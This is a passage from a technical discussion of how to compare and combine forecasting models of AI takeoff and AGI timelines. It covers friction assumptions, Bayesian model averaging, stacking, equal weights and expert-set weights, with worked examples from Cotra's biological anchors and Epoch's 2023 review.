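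The data should also come from the same period. Tadepalli acknowledges that the growth rate for research staff covers the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues use an efficiency estimate from 2024, and research inputs have changed since. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If such compute made up 5% of research spending and grew at that pace for a year, research effort would grow by about 1.5 log points that year instead of 1.1. With efficiency still tripling each year, the threshold would rise from 15% to 21%.

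Finally, the models should hold the same inputs fixed. The 15% threshold assumes that compute doesn't respond to AI progress. If better models also bring in money for more training compute, that effect can make up the shortfall in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. If we ignore the smaller loops, an extra index point that raised research effort by 9% and the developer's budget by a little over 6% would be enough. A forecast with fixed compute and one with growing compute therefore estimate different things, even if their other assumptions match.

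### What the three headline results measure

The AI Futures Model's 38%, Tadepalli's 49% and Cunningham and colleagues' unmet threshold look like three answers to whether an intelligence explosion will happen. They differ on almost every point that needs aligning:

| | AI Futures Model | Tadepalli | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 38% of runs | 49% of draws | 9%, against a threshold of 15% |
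| What counts | Doublings of capability speed up through research taste alone | Growth keeps accelerating as technology advances without limit | AI progress can sustain its own acceleration |
| Period | After AI matches the best human researchers | The long run, with some tasks always left to people | The period since coding agents arrived |

All three results could be correct. The feedback could be too weak today, grow strong enough later, and still not depend on research taste. Tadepalli's model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is what the 38% measures, so averaging 38% and 49% would be meaningless.

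Tadepalli also says that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws that produce an explosion when parameters are drawn from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and the model omits several frictions. The 49% also doesn't measure how fast growth accelerates. At the central efficiency return of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate by about 5%, so a tenfold acceleration takes 47 doublings. These take about 15 years if growth starts at its historical rate, follows the long-run formula from the outset and loses nothing to duplicated work. If growth starts at three times the historical rate, they take about five years. In both cases, the draw counts as an explosion but would miss the example's 24-month deadline.

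To combine these models, the forecaster would have to return to their equations, start each at the 90% date with the same data and the same path for compute, and record T in every run. The AI Futures Model could produce T fairly easily because it already simulates progress over time. Tadepalli's equations could also produce a path of progress, but the forecaster would have to choose starting values that the long-run condition does not need. Cunningham and colleagues' test produces no such path, so it is more useful as evidence about the other models' starting conditions than as a member of the ensemble.

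### Which frictions each model already includes

Before running a model under a friction scenario, the forecaster needs to know whether the model already includes that friction. The table below uses three labels. "Built in" means the published calculation includes the friction. "Can be imposed" means a forecaster can add it by changing an input or capping the path. "Cannot be represented" means adding the friction would require new equations or contradict the calculation's premise. These labels are judgements about each model's structure, and the modellers might dispute some of them.

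If a model already includes a friction, the scenario should change the model's own setting for it. In the example's scenario B, the only remaining friction is steps that only humans can do, so a forecaster using Tadepalli's equations would set the human share and σ rather than add a separate cap of 20. If a model cannot represent a friction, it should not contribute to scenarios that include that friction. Tadepalli's model does not include compute for experiments, so it can inform scenarios A and B but not C or D.

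Historical data can also reflect frictions that the equations omit. Efficiency grew in the past while training runs took months and researchers competed for chips, so estimates of r already include those obstacles at their past strength. When imposing a friction, the forecaster should add only the part that gets worse as research speeds up. For example, a three-month training run did little to slow progress when new models took a year to develop, but it would slow progress a great deal if everything else took a week.

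| Model | Compute for experiments | Data | Human-only tasks | Long training runs | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model and GATE | Built in | Can be imposed | Built in | Can be imposed | Can be imposed |
| Davidson and Houlden | Can be imposed | Can be imposed | Cannot be represented | Can be imposed | Can be imposed |
| AI Futures Model | Built in | Can be imposed | Built in | Can be imposed | Can be imposed |
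| Davidson and colleagues | Can be imposed | Can be imposed | Built in | Can be imposed | Can be imposed |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Built in | Built in | Built in | Cannot be represented | Can be imposed |
| Tadepalli | Cannot be represented | Can be imposed | Built in | Cannot be represented | Can be imposed |
| Burtsev | Can be imposed | Can be imposed | Can be imposed | Built in | Can be imposed |

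## Testing whether Bayesian model averaging can be used

When several takeoff models forecast the same event, the forecaster must decide how much weight to give each one. Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one of the models is true, just as exactly one end point of the friction tree comes true. It gives each model a probability of being the true one, revises those probabilities using data, and uses them as weights in the mixture formula. Takeoff models currently meet few of the conditions for using this method.

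### Bayes' rule for models

Write M_k for a model and D for the observed data. The weight of model k after the data is

w_k = p(D given M_k) · p(M_k) / Σ_j [ p(D given M_j) · p(M_j) ]

Here p(M_k) is the prior, the probability the forecaster gave model M_k before seeing the data, and p(D given M_k) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under that model. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. With two models, it is easier to work with odds. The odds after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor. If the data had a probability of 30% under one model and 10% under the other, even odds become 3 to 1 in favor of the first.

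A takeoff model has uncertain parameters, such as r and β, and the probability of the data depends on their values. "Marginal" means averaged over those values:

p(D given M) = ∫ p(D given θ, M) · p(θ given M) dθ

where θ stands for all the parameters. A computer can estimate this by drawing values of θ from their ranges, calculating the probability of the data for each draw and taking the average.

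This average penalises wide ranges. Suppose two modellers use the same equation, and only values of r between 1.1 and 1.5 fit the data. One draws r evenly from 1.0 to 1.8, and the other from 0.4 to 3.6, a range four times as wide. Only a quarter as many of the second modeller's draws fit the data, so even odds between the two versions become 4 to 1 against the second, although their best fits are equally good. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example. If a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, a bell-shaped prior with a scale of 10 is already almost flat there. Raising the scale to 100 hardly changes the parameter's estimate, but it cuts the model's weight by a factor of about 10. More data do not remove this sensitivity, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019).

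If the models give no probability to the data, the forecaster has nothing to put in the formula for p(D given M_k). Leaving the term out is the same as giving every model an equal value c, which then cancels:

w_k = c · p(M_k) / Σ_j [ c · p(M_j) ] = p(M_k)

If none of the models gives a likelihood for the data, Bayesian model averaging leaves their weights unchanged. A forecaster who starts with 50%, 30% and 20% on three models ends with the same weights, whatever has happened to AI in the meantime. The average may be a fair summary of the forecaster's opinion, but it isn't informed by the data. A likelihood for only one model is not enough, because updating the weights requires comparing likelihoods across models.

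### Two models and one year of data

A forecaster can sometimes build a partial likelihood from a quantity that the models do predict. Suppose one model predicts that a capability index will rise by 18 points in a year, another predicts 15, and the index then rises by 16. (The numbers are invented.) Neither modeller has stated how far the actual figure might miss the prediction, so the forecaster assumes that errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The Bayes factor in favour of the second model is

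exp( [ (16 − 18)² − (16 − 15)² ] / 2s² ) = exp( 3 / 2s² )

Starting from even odds, the weight of the second model depends on s as follows:

| Assumed error, s | Weight of the second model |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99.8% |
| 1 point | 82% |
| 2 points | 59% |
| 4 points | 52% |

Every row uses the same observation, but it ranges from nearly conclusive to nearly worthless depending on the error the forecaster assumed. With an error of 4 points, it would take 16 years of similar results to reach the 82% that one year gives with an error of 1 point.

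The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a separate observation. Twelve monthly estimates of the same annual pace would raise the 52% to about 75% if their errors were independent. The errors usually aren't independent, because consecutive estimates use many of the same AI systems and tests.

Giving the models different errors can even reverse the result. Suppose the first modeller states an error of 4 points and the second an error of 1. If the index rises by only 12 points, the second model's prediction of 15 is closer than the first's prediction of 18. But the first model receives 88% of the weight, because a miss of 6 points is plausible with an error of 4, while a miss of 3 points is very unlikely with an error of 1. This weighting is correct if both modellers stated their errors honestly in advance, but arbitrary if the forecaster made up the errors afterwards.

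### What takeoff models lack

Most takeoff models have no error term for the gap between measurements and predictions. The basic research equation produces a curve, and real measurements never lie exactly on it. Taken literally, the equation gives any value off the curve a probability of zero, so the first measurement would eliminate every such model.

The distribution of paths from a Monte Carlo run partly fills the gap. If the paths cover years that have already happened, the forecaster can check how probable the actual figures were under that distribution. This would be possible for the AI Futures Model but not for Cunningham and colleagues' test, which produces no path.

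The models must also be scored on data that weren't used to fit them. Modellers choose a model's settings to match past growth in compute, research staff and software efficiency. If a forecaster then gives a model more weight for matching the same figures, those figures count twice, and the model with the most adjustable settings has an unfair advantage. A fairer test would fix every setting using data up to the end of 2024, for example, and score the model only on data from 2025 and 2026.

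It may be unclear whether a wrong prediction comes from a model's equations or its inputs. When compute and algorithms improved faster than the Full Takeoff Model had assumed, later users updated those settings and kept the equations. That was reasonable, since the model takes compute growth as an input and doesn't predict it. To test such a model, the forecaster therefore has to score the equations using the inputs that actually occurred, or add a probability distribution for the inputs and score the two together.

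A harder problem is that models with very different forecasts can fit the available data almost equally well. The table compares the basic equation, with λ set to 0.5, and the CES function from the first section, with ρ set to −0.2. It shows how much faster progress becomes under each equation when research labour grows and the compute for experiments stays fixed.

| Research labour | Basic equation | CES function |
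|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.41 times | 1.40 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6.0 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 15 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 times |

No realistic measurement could distinguish 1.41 from 1.40. Any data in which labour had only doubled would give the models nearly equal likelihoods, so the weights would stay close to the prior. The difference that matters, between a ceiling of 32 and no ceiling, concerns amounts of labour that no laboratory has had yet.

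### When none of the models is true

Bayesian model averaging has another condition, which more data cannot satisfy. The prior probabilities add up to one, so they leave no room for the possibility that every model is wrong. Statisticians distinguish three situations, and Yao and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

- **M-closed:** one of the models in the set generated the data, although nobody knows which.
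- **M-complete:** the true model is outside the set, but the forecaster uses the set anyway because its models are easier to compute or explain.
- **M-open:** the true model is outside the set, and nobody can write it down.

Some statisticians, including Le and Clarke (2016) in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve "M-open" for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true model. Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024) explain in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* that conventional Bayesian model averaging assumes the M-closed case. The usual software starts by giving every model an equal chance of being the true one.

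Takeoff models are M-open under either definition that allows a true model to exist. None of the models compared in the previous section includes all five frictions, and nobody knows how to write an equation that covers chips, data, laboratories and governments together.

In the M-closed case, more data push the weights towards the true model. In the M-open case, they still push the weights towards a single model, the one closest to the truth as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, even if it is only slightly less wrong than the others. This happens because each observation multiplies the Bayes factor, so a small average advantage grows exponentially.

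The index example shows how unstable the weights can be. The two models predict 18 and 15, with an error of 1 point, and suppose the forecaster collects 20 independent readings. If the readings average 16.4, the model that predicts 15 receives 99.8% of the weight, but if they average 16.6, the model that predicts 18 does. That difference of 0.2 points is about the size of the sampling error, and both models are wrong by about a point and a half in either case.

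Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, found the same concentration with real data. For each of three hazards (hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires), they had a language model write 250 candidate statistical programs to predict American counties' expected losses. Bayesian model averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on a single program for each hazard, even though there were only 20 counties to learn from and no reason to believe that any of the programs was true.

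A high weight also doesn't show that a model is good. Suppose the index had risen by 22 points in the first year. With an error of 1 point, the model that predicted 18 would receive almost all the weight, although it gave a rise of at least 22 points a chance of only about 3 in 100,000. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends tracking such failures separately instead of treating a model's high weight as confirmation. Nold and colleagues do this with posterior predictive checks. The modeller fits the model, generates many artificial data sets from it and checks whether the real data would be unusual among them. A takeoff model that fails this check on efficiency growth needs to be revised even if its weight is high.

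### Stacking

Stacking drops the idea that a weight is the probability of a model being true. It chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate. The modeller removes one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the observation left out. After repeating this for every observation, the modeller looks for the weights that maximise

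Σ_i log Σ_k w_k · p(y_i given the other observations, M_k)

with no weight below zero and a total of one. Yao and colleagues, who extended the method from single-number predictions to whole distributions, recommend it for the M-open case.

Stacking scores the mixture as a whole, so a model can gain weight by covering outcomes that the others miss. In the example with 20 readings, if the readings scatter around their average as the models assume, stacking gives the second model a weight of about 56% when the average is 16.4 and about 44% when it is 16.6. The small change in the data now changes the weights only slightly.

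In Bhide and colleagues' experiment, a version of stacking divided the weight for hurricanes mainly between two programs, at 76% and 24%. Bayesian model averaging had chosen a different program. On 10 counties held back for testing, the two methods scored almost the same in every task. Stacking was therefore less overconfident about which program to trust, but it did not improve the predictions. With so few counties, the experiment could not have detected a modest difference.

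Stacking needs observations of the kind of outcome the forecaster wants to predict, and no takeoff has occurred. A forecaster could stack the models on quarterly figures for software efficiency, but the weights would reflect accuracy over one quarter under today's conditions. If two models predict quarterly figures of 1.41 and 1.40, almost any division of weight between them scores equally well, so the weights would be an arbitrary guide to which model to trust at 10,000 times today's labour.

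Yao and colleagues would ideally avoid weights altogether by writing a larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases. For the two equations in the table, research input could be

R = ( a·E^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ )^(λ/ρ)

Setting a to zero removes experiment compute and leaves L^λ, as in the basic equation. Setting a to one half and λ to 1 gives the CES function. The forecaster can then draw a, ρ and λ at random, including values between the two original models. For closely related equations, this is better than giving each a weight. It doesn't supply the missing evidence, though, because the result at very high levels of labour still depends on the ranges the forecaster chose for a and ρ.

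### A defence of priors on imperfect models

Some statisticians use Bayesian model averaging even though they accept that all the models are wrong. Steel quotes Edward George, who argued in 1999 that averaging can still predict better than any single model chosen from the set. A weighted mixture can take shapes that none of its members can, so it may come closer to a truth outside the set. Steel interprets the prior as a belief about which models would be "useful proxies for" the process that generated the data, so a person can give a model a prior of 30% without thinking it might be literally true. Le and Clarke similarly describe such a weight as a kind of pseudo-belief, the weight a person would place on the model as a tool for prediction.

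Steel's view answers the complaint that a prior on false models is incoherent. A forecaster can sensibly be 30% sure that the AI Futures Model will turn out to be the best guide among the available models, and the probabilities for "best guide" add up to one. But the mixture formula then requires the probability of the outcome given that the model is the best guide. That isn't the model's own forecast, because the best of five poor models may still be wrong by years. A forecaster who takes Steel's view should widen each model's distribution before mixing, by an amount that can't be derived from the model itself.

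George's argument also concerns averages whose weights come from data. Economists often have such data. One widely used data set that Steel describes covers growth in 72 countries between 1960 and 1992, with 41 possible explanations of why some grew faster. Earlier studies that examined one theory at a time identified either institutions or trade as the dominant cause of development, but studies that averaged over many models found that institutions, trade and geography all mattered. Takeoff forecasters also have competing theories, but they have no comparable data for weighting them.

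### Updating on the absence of AGI

In at least one AI forecast, data do change the weights. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated when people would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. Davidson deliberately ignored everything AI systems had achieved. The evidence was how long people had been trying to develop AGI, how many researchers and how much compute they had used, and that they had not succeeded by the end of 2020.

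In the simplest version, each year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, is a trial that might have produced AGI. The chance of success per trial is constant but unknown. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, written 1/γ, and lowers the estimate after every failure. A second setting, the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly it falls. With that setting at 1, the chance that the first n trials all fail is

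(γ − 1) / (γ + n − 1)

This is a genuine likelihood. Each choice of γ is a separate model, and each gave a definite probability to the 64 failures between 1956 and 2020. Davidson starts one calculation with equal weights on three values:

| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight before | Weight after | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 33% | 7.4% | 18% |
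| 1/100 | 61% | 33% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 33% | 56% | 1.5% |

Updating the weights lowers the combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%, because what happened had a probability of only 12% under the most optimistic model.

The update can be large when a model is overconfident. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events that have never happened, uses a first-trial probability of one half. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that people at the Dartmouth conference who followed the rule would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online discussion of the work, Davidson considers someone who initially gives this rule 80% weight and the impossibility of AGI 20%. By 2020, the failure to develop AGI so far has raised the weight on impossibility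 above 90%. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead, that weight rises only to 29%.

The data change the weights much less for the values Davidson considers plausible. Equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 become 39% and 61%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 5.2% to 4.4%. The shift is small because 64 years of failure were likely under both models. Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, and it depends mainly on the first-trial probability and on initial weights that Davidson says come from intuition. Davidson also concedes that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced the choice of plausible values. If so, the same evidence affected the forecast twice, through the prior and through the update.

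The framework also cannot account for partial progress. If the forecaster updates on AGI not having arrived by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remain. The rapid improvement of AI systems in the five years to 2025 has no effect, because Davidson deliberately excluded such evidence.

Takeoff forecasters can't copy the method by counting the years without a takeoff. Most of their models begin when AI automates a large share of research. Before then, these models all give the absence of a takeoff a probability close to 100%, so the Bayes factor between any two of them stays close to 1.

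### Measurements that could separate the models

A measurement is useful if rival models predict clearly different values for it well before takeoff is over. The timing is the harder requirement to meet. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to the power law and the A log A curve from the previous section, which start at the same level and speed, and the power law is exactly right. The forecaster measures software efficiency once, with a typical error of 35%, and the reading falls on the power-law curve.

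| Time of the measurement | Weight of the power law |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% |
| 9 months | 60% |
| 10 months | 79% |
| 11 months | 99.5% |

The evidence is useless for the first six months and becomes conclusive only a month before the power law reaches infinity. Reducing the measurement error would help more than waiting, because with an error of 5%, a measurement at nine months would already be conclusive.

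Measuring several quantities could help distinguish the models earlier. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in each of their models from elasticities, which a laboratory would need to measure. One is the gain in research speed from each extra point of AI capability, which they roughly estimate at 9% based on engineers' reports of working four times as fast. If the true speedup is anywhere from twofold to eightfold, the gain is between 4% and 13% per point. That range overlaps with the previous section's thresholds for self-sustaining progress, which ran from 7% to 21% depending on the growth rates used.

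We could also use research speed to test how far AI labour can replace human work. In Tadepalli's equations, the limit on the speed-up depends on the share of work left to people and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI does 80% of the work, roughly Anthropic's figure for code, research can go at most 5 times faster with σ at 0 and about 60 times faster with σ at 0.61. If AI does only 26%, Anthropic's figure for research and development as a whole, the limits are 1.4 and 2.2 times. The reported fourfold gain is therefore possible for both values of σ if AI does 80% of the work, and for neither if it does 26%. We can't use it to distinguish between the values until the share of work AI does is settled.

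A laboratory could test whether weak links limit its research speed by listing its research tasks, randomly assigning some of them to be done without AI, and repeating the experiment with each new generation of AI models. If weak links were the limit, individual tasks would keep getting faster while whole projects stopped speeding up.

Algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories is the other important unknown. The highest and lowest growth rates that Tadepalli pools imply efficiencies that differ by almost a factor of three after one year. Laboratories could estimate the rate much more precisely, since they know how much compute each training run used and what the resulting model could do. They would also have to record research labour and experiment compute separately, since the two have grown together in the past. The most informative test would give similar research teams the same experiment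 compute and very different amounts of AI labour. With 100 times the labour, the two equations in the earlier table predict 10-fold and 6-fold gains, a difference that a careful experiment might detect.

Tests of the AI systems themselves are public and frequent, but they are poor at distinguishing between competing models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examines METR's time horizons, which both the AI Futures Model and Tadepalli use. It compares three statistical curves relating task length to success by scoring them on held-out results from 26 AI systems. For most individual systems, the uncertainty is too large to tell which curve predicts better, and a difference appears only when the results are pooled. The standard curve fits worst for middling systems from the GPT-4 era. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so results from the systems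 closest to takeoff provide the least evidence about which curve is right.

Modellers could supply the missing likelihoods by fixing every setting in their models and publishing a probability distribution for software efficiency, research speed and time horizons before each new set of measurements. A forecaster would then have a likelihood for each model and would not need to invent an error distribution afterwards.

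## Setting model weights without likelihoods

Until modellers publish such distributions, a forecaster has to set the weights for takeoff models some other way. The usual options are to weight every model equally, ask experts, give more weight to models whose past predictions came true, or give less weight to models that largely repeat each other. Each option produces weights that add up to one and so fit the mixture formula, but what the weights mean depends on the option used.

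### What a weight can mean

A weight of 30% on a model might be the probability that the model is true, the probability that it is the best in the set, or a rating of how much somebody trusts it, rescaled so that all the ratings add up to one.

Seismologists have argued for years about whether the weights in a logic tree are probabilities. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) suspected that the branches of real logic trees are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, in which case the weights can't be probabilities that each branch is true. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the axioms of probability are an obstacle only for people who think a branch represents a model as "true". The weights can instead be probabilities that each model is the best guide in the set, as the previous section described.

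The reply works once someone defines "best". One takeoff model might best predict when coding is automated, and another how fast progress goes afterwards. A forecaster interested in T, the time to the milestone in the running example, could define the best model as the one that gave the highest probability to the value of T that occurs. The forecaster then needs to widen each model's distribution, as before.

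Marzocchi and colleagues think the logic tree has both conceptual and practical drawbacks, and they treat its branches as a sample of the models that scientists might defend. Bommer similarly requires that the branches and weights together represent a continuous distribution. If the branches are a sample, a model's weight also covers similar models that no one has written down, so a lone model in a neglected area might deserve a high weight even if nobody especially trusts it.

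Asking people whether they would bet on a model helps to show what they mean by its weight. Nobody can collect on a bet that a takeoff model is true, because no observation would establish that. A bet that a model will prove the best of five can pay out after takeoff, if both sides agree in advance on how to score the models. Someone who would refuse both bets but still give a model a weight of 30% is expressing trust, and twice as much trust doesn't necessarily mean twice the probability.

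Some models only set a limit, so they shouldn't have a weight. If a calculation shows that T cannot exceed 15 years, the forecaster should cut off the other models' distributions at 15 years. Giving the calculation a weight of 10% would instead mean assigning a 10% chance to T being close to 15 years.

### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, set the best-known judgement-based weights in AI forecasting. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much compute the training would need, so she took six guesses from biology and assigned a weight to each. The figures below assume the algorithms of 2020 and are in FLOP, the single arithmetic operations a computer performs.

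| Anchor | Basis of the guess | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with slower feedback | 10^34 | 30% |
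| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All six guesses are much too low | – | 10% |

The last row works like a residual branch, but only in one direction, because the table assigns no probability to all six guesses being too high. The 2022 explainer *Biological Anchors* suggests that evolution's total computation is relevant only as an extreme upper bound, yet the table gives the evolution anchor a 10% chance of being right.

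The weights matter less than they seem to. If we treat each anchor as a single value and give all six 15%, the median requirement stays at 10^34 FLOP, but the chance that 10^32 FLOP or less would be enough rises from 20% to 30%. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the model's dates barely change even if all the weight goes to the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days.

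According to the essay, the main error was in an input that affected every anchor. Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, mostly on the evidence of one study of image recognition, and later data put the growth at about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the other inputs, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At a steady 3.6-fold, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes less than 12. Moving the target by an order of magnitude changes the date by one or two years, so no set of weights on the anchors could have made up for the error in growth. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

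One reviewer of Cotra's draft argued against averaging her model with others. People who think data is the real bottleneck, for example, can replace her trend for algorithms with one for data, and so keep one model and argue about its inputs. This approach resembles the larger model that Yao and colleagues recommend. It works well for disagreements that fit within the framework, but less well for a rival model that starts from economic history and has no term for training compute.

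### Epoch's 2023 review

In a 2023 literature review, Epoch AI weighted whole forecasts of transformative or general AI, five from models and five based on judgement. Its staff estimated how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate, and that each forecaster's or group's forecasts were well calibrated. Epoch rescaled each staff member's answers to add up to one and averaged them across the eight who responded.

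| Model | Median date | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2052 | 50% | 14% to 83% |
| Semi-informative priors | After 2100 | 28% | 8% to 50% |
| Phase transitions (past shifts to faster economic growth) | After 2100 | 16% | 4% to 29% |
| Insights (the share of necessary discoveries already made) | After 3000 | 3% | 0% to 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 2064 | 3% | 0% to 7% |

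The weighted mixture of the models had a median of 2089. The judgement-based forecasts had medians from 2039 to 2060, and their weighted combination had a median of 2045. Epoch combined the judgement-based forecasts by averaging the logarithms of the odds, because it judged that each forecast already took everything into account.

The review mixes different meanings of a weight. Epoch asked for something close to a probability of truth, then described the results as a rough guide to "relative trustworthiness". It used the law of total probability to justify averaging the models, but that requires exactly one model's assumptions to be right. Rescaling the weights to sum to 100% also removed any doubt about the whole set of models. Suppose a respondent gives one model a 30% chance of being accurate and the other four 5% each, leaving a 50% chance that none is accurate. Rescaling changes the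 weights to 60% and 10% each, which leaves no probability that all five are inaccurate.

A reader in the forum discussion of Epoch's review raised a different objection, that brain emulation is a separate route to transformative AI and can succeed whether or not Cotra's model of machine learning is right. Cotra's model gives a 47% chance by 2050, and the emulation model gives 25%. If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%, but any weighted average of the two lies between 25% and 47%. Epoch replied that many of the other models implicitly include emulation. That is fair for the models based on economic history, but it means the set contains both overlapping models and models of separate routes, and a weighted average is not the right way to combine either kind.

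Takeoff models can have the same problem. One model might describe acceleration through better software and another through automated chip production, and both could happen. The forecaster should combine such models in one set of equations, as the network model of Davidson and colleagues does, and use weights only for models that give rival accounts of the same process.

Another reader asked how to combine the two medians, 2089 and 2045. Averaging them would count some evidence twice, because some of the judgements were based partly on the models. Cotra's personal forecast, one of the five judgements, came from an updated version of her model, and Holden Karnofsky's drew on several of the models in the first group. Epoch describes the models as useful for forming a prior and the judgements as closer to a posterior, which means the judgements already take the models into account.

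#### What happened to the forecasts

The staff's weights of 50% and 28% now apply to two models that disagree even more than they did at the time of the 2023 review. Before the review, in 2022, Cotra had brought her own median forward to about 2040, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls dates in the 2050s no longer plausible. With newer data, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the successor to Cotra's model, gives a date of about 2030, while the semi-informative model's chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen from 8% to 4.6%.

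Leaving a forecast out gives it a weight of zero. Epoch omitted Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts from its review because he had explained them less fully, not because they seemed less likely to be right. Kokotajlo has since helped to build the AI Futures Model, and in a 2026 update the AI Futures Project moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone comes earlier than most of those in the review, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

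It is too early to say which staff members weighted the models best. AGI has not been invented yet, as the essay acknowledges, so the verdict that Cotra's dates were twenty years too late compares her forecast with other people's current forecasts.

### Equal weights and the forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights are the simplest alternative to asking experts, and they have a good record. In *Combination forecasts of output growth in a seven-country data set*, James Stock and Mark Watson (2004) found that simple combinations such as the mean were among the most successful, while methods that relied heavily on each forecast's recent performance did worse. They called this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights tuned to past accuracy ought to do better than equal weights.

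The usual explanation is estimation error, which Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis set out in *A simple explanation of the forecast combination puzzle* (2009). Suppose two models make unbiased predictions with independent errors, and their error variances are 1 and 1.5. If the better model has weight w, the combined forecast's error variance is

w² · 1 + (1 − w)² · 1.5

The error variance is lowest at w = 0.6, where it equals 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, which is 4% worse. If the estimated weight misses 0.6 by an amount d, the error variance rises by 2.5d², so a miss of more than 0.1 makes the estimated weight worse than equal weights. With n past predictions, the typical miss is about 0.48/√n. The forecaster therefore needs more than 20 independent past predictions before estimated weights are better on average. With eight predictions, the expected error variance is about 0.67.

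The same arithmetic applies to weights chosen by experts. In this example, an expert improves on an equal split only by giving the better model between 50% and 70% of the weight. An expert who correctly identifies the better model but gives it 80% makes the forecast worse than an equal split would.

Equal weights fail when one model is much worse than the others. With two models, an equal average is less accurate than the better model alone if the worse model's error variance is more than three times as large. The forecaster therefore has to exclude bad models before weighting the rest, which also takes judgement. The evidence for the puzzle comes mostly from short-term economic forecasts, where weights estimated from a few data points are unreliable. Takeoff forecasters have even fewer data points, but the evidence doesn't show that the available takeoff models are about equally good.

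The result also depends on what counts as a separate model. Weighting Epoch's five models equally gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Giving half the weight to the two models of specific technologies and half to the three based on broad historical patterns raises it to 23%. The difference would be larger if somebody had published three more versions of Cotra's model.

Fisheries scientists face this choice whenever they combine models of a fish stock. *Key decisions* (Ducharme-Barth and Vincent, 2022) compared two ensembles for swordfish in the South Pacific. One contained all 243 combinations of three levels for five biological assumptions, and the other drew combinations from a joint distribution that made implausible ones rare. Every model had equal weight within its ensemble, but the two ensembles differed in their central estimates and amounts of uncertainty. Drawing from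 a distribution is therefore a way of setting weights, and Ducharme-Barth and Vincent note that people then argue about the distribution instead of the weights.

### Getting better weights from experts

Weights set by judgement can vary widely even within one organisation. Among Epoch's respondents, the highest weight on Cotra's model was about six times the lowest. Epoch attributes much of the disagreement to whether people preferred models built on detailed trends or on broad historical patterns. Familiarity also mattered, since most respondents already knew and trusted the two judgement-based forecasts that received the most weight.

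People may also trust a model because they like its answer. Respondents who gave more weight to Cotra's model also tended to give more weight to her personal forecast. This could be because they had a consistent view of her method or because they liked its dates. If experts weight models by their answers, the average mostly reflects what they already believed. An organiser can reduce this bias by showing experts the equations and input data of each takeoff model, and collecting their weights before revealing any value of T. This is harder with famous models because the experts already know the results.

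The organiser should also ask experts how likely it is that no model in the set is adequate, and keep that probability as a separate residual. Experts should explain their weights. For example, Epoch's staff gave brain emulation a low weight partly because its compute projections had not come true, a reason others can check.

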